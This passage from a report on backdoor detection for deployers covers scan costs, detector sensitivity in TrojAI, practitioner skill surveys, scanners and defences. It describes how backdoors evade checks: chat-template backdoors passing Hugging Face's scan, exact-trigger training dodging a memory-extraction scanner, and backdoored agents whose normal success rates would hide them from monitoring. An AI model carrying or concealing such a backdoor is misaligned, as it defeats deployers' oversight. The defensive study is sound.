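Open-weight models passed a trillion parameters in 2025. At 16 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 2,000 GB, which would fill 25 GPUs with 80 GB each. Fine-tuning all the weights in the ordinary way would require about 200 of these GPUs. If such a model used all its parameters for every token, the last three checks would cost 14 times as much as for the smaller model, or about $19,000 to $25,000.

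Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, uses about 32 billion of its trillion. Scanning it therefore takes less than half the arithmetic of scanning an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model. But the deployer still has to rent 25 GPUs to hold all the weights, at a total of $75 an hour, and may not be able to keep them all busy. The true cost probably lies between an estimate based on the arithmetic alone and one based on the number of GPUs. Storing the weights at 8 bits would halve that number.

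A deployer also has to repeat the checks whenever the weights change. An organisation that runs ten 70-billion-parameter models and updates each one monthly would need 120 scans a year and spend between $160,000 and $210,000 on them.

The deployer can reuse the five clean fine-tuned models in later scans as long as the base model stays the same. Li and colleagues' threshold-setting procedure starts from the suspect model, so strictly speaking the deployer has to repeat it after each update. Reusing the old threshold would cut the annual bill to about $27,000 to $43,000, but the threshold might no longer fit the updated model.

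Attacks can be much cheaper. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) report planting backdoors for less than $30 each in AI usage fees, in models that process images and text.

### Small adapters

Lack of computing power rarely prevents a deployer from checking a LoRA adapter. A rank-16 adapter that changes four 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers contains 16.8 million weights and takes up 34 MB, compared with 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. An ordinary laptop can compute the singular values of the adapter's updates.

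Reference adapters are affordable too. The detectors of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. If training one takes ten minutes on one GPU, all 500 take 83 hours and cost $250. An organisation that receives many adapters for the same base model could recover that cost quickly.

Making those 100 poisoned adapters resemble what a real attacker would produce is harder. A deployer can easily pay for another 100 but doesn't know which triggers, behaviours and training settings an attacker would use. It also has to build a new set for each base model.

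## Who can run the checks, and what other teams can do

A deployer that can pay for the computing time still needs someone who can set up a scan, notice when it has gone wrong and decide what to do about the result. Most detectors are research software written by people who knew a good deal about the models they were testing.

### The decisions in a scan

A detector may return a single score, but that score depends on several choices:

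| Decision | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|
| Which layer to examine | How the architecture works, and where in it a backdoor is likely to show |
| Which clean inputs to use | What the model will meet in service, and who has handled the data |
| Which reference models to compare with | The suspect's architecture, its base model and roughly how someone trained it |
| Which settings and threshold to use | Statistics, and how many false alarms the organisation can investigate |
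| Whether a flagged pattern is a backdoor or a natural weakness | The model's subject, and what its training data could have taught it by accident |

A wrong choice seldom produces an error message. If a deployer examines a layer where the network has already merged clean and poisoned examples, the scan runs normally and finds nothing. Hayase and colleagues suspected that this merging had occurred in some of their own experiments.

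Choosing clean inputs takes some suspicion as well as technical skill. A team testing a traffic-sign classifier needs pictures from the roads where it will be used, and a reason to believe that nobody has tampered with them. It can't rely on pictures from the model's supplier, who may be the attacker.

A threshold is hard to choose because a score can look like a probability without being one. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI submission whose team restricted its scores to two values, 0 and 0.92. This worked well under that round's scoring rule, and the submission achieved the lowest cross-entropy in the round, although another submission ranked the models better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992 compared with 0.958. A deployer might mistake a score of 0.92 for a 92% chance of a backdoor.

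A flag can be hard to interpret even when the scan recovers a trigger. FEUD, another method from the programme, searches for a patch that fools the model, uses an AI model to describe it in words, and then uses an image generator to redraw it more clearly. Its developers entered it in a 2024 competition on an image classifier with 16 planted triggers. The organisers showed the recovered triggers to 100 people, who had to pick the right description from eight options. For the 12 triggers that competitors knew in advance, the share who chose correctly ranged from 3% for an apple to 92% for a clownfish, and averaged 45%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. FEUD had the second-best average in the competition, although it was designed for patches and several of the triggers were of other kinds. A deployer has a harder task, because they have no list of options and don't know whether anyone planted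 a trigger.

Someone also has to judge whether the model could have learned the pattern by accident. That takes knowledge of the subject that a machine learning engineer may not have, such as what usually stands next to a military base.

### How much the settings matter

Reese and colleagues measured how much a detector's verdicts change with its settings. They took two of the best detectors from the August 2022 round on object detection, varied one setting at a time within its working range, retrained the detector, and ran it on the same 119 models. They tried 128 values of each setting, which gave 15,232 verdicts per setting. They counted a verdict as wrong if a clean model scored above 0.5 or a backdoored model scored below 0.5.

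The first detector came from a team led by the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) and had a ROC-AUC of 0.987. It uses gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees:

| Setting varied | Wrong verdicts | Share of 15,232 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of features used to build the trees | 3,135 | 20.6% |
| Learning rate | 1,559 | 10.2% |
| Number of trees | 920 | 6.0% |
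| Maximum depth of a tree | 818 | 5.4% |
| Minimum examples needed to split a branch | 212 | 1.4% |
| Minimum examples at the end of a branch | 158 | 1.0% |

Of the 119 models, the detector misjudged an average of about one in the bottom row and about 24 in the top row. Most of the mistakes in the top row were false alarms, which made up 27% of the verdicts on clean models.

An expert could avoid some of these mistakes, because the wrong verdicts for the bottom two settings in the table came from a distinct range of values. For the top two settings, the values that gave right and wrong verdicts overlapped heavily, so no range was clearly safe.

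The second detector, from a team that included Purdue and Rutgers, was steadier. Its error rate stayed between 6.7% and 9.1% whichever of its five settings the evaluators varied. For two of the settings, the total was exactly 1,024 errors, which is what eight models misjudged at all 128 values would produce, so these settings probably made no difference. The detector's ROC-AUC of 0.992 was higher than the ICSI detector's, but at a threshold of 0.5 it made more errors than the ICSI detector did with good settings.

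The experiment covered only two detectors and one round, and a sensible user would keep the recommended values instead of trying the whole range. But the developers could choose those values using labelled models from the round. A deployer with a different kind of model usually has no labelled models, so they can't find out whether the recommended values still work.

Repeating a scan with several settings may help. In a test on models that detect malware in PDF files, Reese and colleagues found that one detector's scores varied more on the models it misjudged. An unstable score is therefore a reason to distrust the verdict, though a stable one can still be wrong.

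The TrojAI teams needed "significant work" to adapt a technique from one domain to another, such as from images to text, even when the basic idea stayed the same. Reese and colleagues also infer that much of the effort in each round went into tuning detectors for that round. These teams were specialists with hundreds of labelled models to practise on and a leaderboard that showed their progress. An ordinary deployer would have to do the same work without the labelled models or the leaderboard.

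### What organisations have

Research on practitioners suggests that few organisations had the necessary skills a few years ago. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Their subject was attacks on machine learning systems, including backdoors:

- Five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of such attacks.
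- Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28.)
- Six were ready to assign staff to the problem, all of them large organisations or government bodies.
- Four named backdoors as the attack that would affect them most. None named an attack on the supply chain.

Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries were already secure against these attacks. One organisation that rented machine learning as a service expected the provider to deal with the problem.

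*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of attacks on machine learning. Only 24 people (17.3%) reported all three. These figures are probably too high for practitioners in general. The researchers recruited partly from an online community for a toolbox that tests models against attacks, and nine people declined to take part because they knew too little about the subject, had never come across it or thought it irrelevant to their work.

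An organisation doesn't need all three kinds of knowledge in one person, as long as the people who have them work together. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, found that they often don't. The researchers interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through a freelancing platform. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine learning, and all but one had never implemented a defence. Machine learning and security teams had little contact, and it was unclear who was responsible for protecting a model. Only one participant, who worked in defence, had colleagues who specialised in the security of machine learning. That participant estimated that one practitioner in ten could read the academic papers, where most backdoor detectors are described.

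All these studies predate the widespread use of downloaded language models, and organisations may have hired more specialists since. A newer study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), uses a questionnaire about respondents' experience in cybersecurity and machine learning and whether they have met a security issue in a machine learning project. These general questions wouldn't show how many organisations can scan a model for backdoors, and the three older studies didn't measure that either. The older results make it likely that few could at the time, but they don't give a figure for today.

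### What help is available

With a research toolkit, a team doesn't have to write its own detectors. BackdoorBench, which Wu and colleagues maintain, offers 32 defences, documentation and models to practise on. But it is of limited use to a deployer with a finished model. Its developers classify only two of the 32 defences, Neural Cleanse and AEVA, as methods for determining whether such a model has a backdoor. The others are mostly for repairing a model or finding poisoned data or inputs. The toolkit's 20 attacks were designed for images, so it isn't much help with a chatbot.

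The developers also left out methods that had too many settings or gave unstable results. This makes the toolkit easier to use, but a deployer who wants one of those methods must use the original research code. The code's age also matters, because Reese and colleagues observed that TrojAI's detectors did poorly on newer architectures.

Model repositories and security companies offer scans that need no expertise, but many of these look for malicious code in the file rather than learned behaviour. Some models come in Python's "pickle" format, which can run code as soon as someone loads the file. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository on Hugging Face whose files ran commands on the user's computer, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but the public could still access it.

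A deployer can avoid this attack by accepting only SafeTensors files, a format designed to hold weights without executable code. But the format does not protect against malicious behaviour in the model itself, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out. A backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers, which a SafeTensors file stores like any others.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that a model can pass Hugging Face's security scan and still contain a backdoor. Hugging Face checks uploaded models for known malware, unsafe loading code, suspicious model formats and vulnerable binary files. The researchers uploaded several language models with a backdoor in the chat template, the text that puts a conversation into the format the model takes as input. The completed scan of one of these models raised no warnings. Unlike weights, a template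 is readable text, so even a team without machine learning expertise can compare it with the original publisher's version.

Scanners that do examine learned behaviour are newer. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes the company's malware scanning, which it offers for high-visibility models in its Foundry service, from the memory-extraction scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues. Backdoors in language models are often "fuzzy", meaning that part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, can set them off. This helps the memory-extraction scanner find a trigger without guessing the exact text. The scanner would presumably help less against an attacker who trains the model to respond only to the exact trigger, as some attackers did in the experiments described earlier.

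Microsoft reports a low false-positive rate for its scanner, but says it works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that a developer plants to identify copies of its own model. The researchers have not tried it on models that process images as well as text, and they recommend it as one part of a wider defence. CrowdStrike, a security company, has developed a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment.

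A team could instead pay an outside evaluator, who could spread the cost of reference models and specialist staff over many clients. As TrojAI was ending, its programme manager, Kristopher Reese, said he hoped for something similar in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*. He imagined an "Underwriters Lab" for AI models, like the American company that certifies the safety of electrical products. He also hoped for a commercial antivirus system for models and thought some of the programme's teams might spin off companies. In the final report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues still described standardised testing as a growing need.

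Without a recognised certificate, deployers have to judge the evaluator's work themselves, which they can do without being able to run a scan. They can ask which kinds of trigger and response the scan covers, who trained the backdoored models used to test it, and how many clean models from unrelated developers it wrongly flagged. An evaluator who doesn't know how many clean models were flagged can't say how strongly a flag suggests a backdoor.

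### Whether AI agents remove the need for experts

AI agents can do much of the technical work, such as installing a toolkit, adapting the code to a new architecture and repeating a scan with a hundred different settings. If these tasks were the main obstacle, most teams could soon scan models without a specialist.

But an agent's verdict depends on what the team can give it. In earlier experiments that Bulut describes, a leading language model received the weights of small fine-tuned models and a place to run its own analysis code. It picked the backdoored model in all 17 pairs when it could compare it with a clean version of the same fine-tune, but it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when it had to judge each one alone, as a deployer nearly always must.

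Bulut's later method, the one-page summary of weight changes described earlier, worked much better on single models. But someone in the organisation has to supply the trusted base model, the clean fine-tuned models and an accurate description of the update. The results also depend on the reviewer, and an open-weight language model that Bulut ran locally flagged none of the 47 backdoored models. A team that can't send information about its models to an outside company may therefore get no benefit from it.

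An agent can also return no verdict. Bulut cites a study in which two leading language models audited 103 public checkpoints that the researchers had not edited. One of the two models flagged a single checkpoint and gave no verdict on the other 102. Giving no verdict is more honest than declaring a checkpoint clean, but the deployer still has to decide whether to use it.

Automation therefore reduces the need for engineers more than the need for judgement. Automation also makes it easier to run a scan whose assumptions nobody in the organisation understands.

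### Protection that doesn't depend on a scan

The TrojAI report is the closest thing to official advice on the subject. In it, Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated "AI Red Team" or a certification body test models before deploying them in critical systems. They also advise combining careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filtering of inputs and outputs, ordinary cybersecurity, and continuous monitoring. Most small teams can't follow the first recommendation, but much of the second doesn't require detecting a backdoor.

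This advice isn't binding, but Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act creates a related duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. It requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pretrained components, but it doesn't prescribe a backdoor scan. The duty falls mainly on the system's provider, though a deployer can become the provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system or selling it under its own name. The European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so a deployer should check which date applies.

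**Provenance and signed files.** A digital signature lets a deployer confirm that a file comes from a particular publisher and that nobody has changed it since. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that developers should sign and record both weights and training data, as they do for software, so that a platform can verify which checkpoint it runs. If someone later discovers a backdoor in a published model, a team that has kept the file's hash can tell whether it is running the affected version. If it is, the team will need a replacement, because it can't remove the backdoor from the weights the way it would delete a bad entry from a database. Keeping a second model ready is a sensible precaution.

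Many model files have no signature to check. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that Hugging Face has introduced signing but that few people use it, and that no standard integrity check works across platforms. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, people also redistribute models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on ordinary computers, without signatures or any record of who has handled them. Even a valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already in the file when the publisher signed it.

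A team can download the original model from its developer and do any fine-tuning itself, instead of using a stranger's modified copy. This avoids files such as the "abliterated" models that Harabor and colleagues counted. The team can also check its own work more easily, because it holds the fine-tuning data and can have people inspect it. An attacker could still have compromised the original developer, or planted poisoned text on the web before the developer collected it. A well-known developer has more to lose from a backdoor and more people looking for one, but neither fact proves that the model is clean.

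**Monitoring in use.** A deployer can record what a model does and raise an alarm when something looks wrong, but how well this works depends heavily on what the deployer monitors. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested backdoored AI agents on tasks such as customer service and web browsing. The backdoored agents completed as many tasks as clean ones, so a team that watched only the success rate would not have detected the backdoors. Monitoring individual actions is more promising. For example, an agent that handles refunds has no reason to export the customer database, so a simple rule can catch the attempt even if the team doesn't know the trigger.

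Monitoring leaves the risk of the first attack, because an alarm that goes off after an agent has sent out confidential files comes too late to recover them. Monitoring also can't catch harmful output that looks normal, such as a subtle security hole in otherwise good code. Teams that use a model to write code should review and test that code as they would a stranger's. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* also calls for external checks, because attackers can poison even a model trained to follow secure practices.

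**Limits on what the model may do.** These limits are the most dependable of the four measures because they work the same whether the model has a planted backdoor, a natural weakness or neither. Minnich and colleagues describe the danger of a coding agent running an attacker's code. The damage will be much smaller if the agent works in an isolated environment with no passwords and can contact only a short list of approved addresses. The system can also require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments or deletions. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, since a backdoored model may ignore an instruction in its prompt.

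An agent with few permissions can do less useful work. Limiting permissions also doesn't help when the model's ordinary output is the danger. For example, a car's classifier can mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign without exceeding its permissions. The car's designers need an independent source of information, such as a map that records where the stop signs are. A second classifier from another developer can also help, unless both developers trained on the same poisoned pictures.
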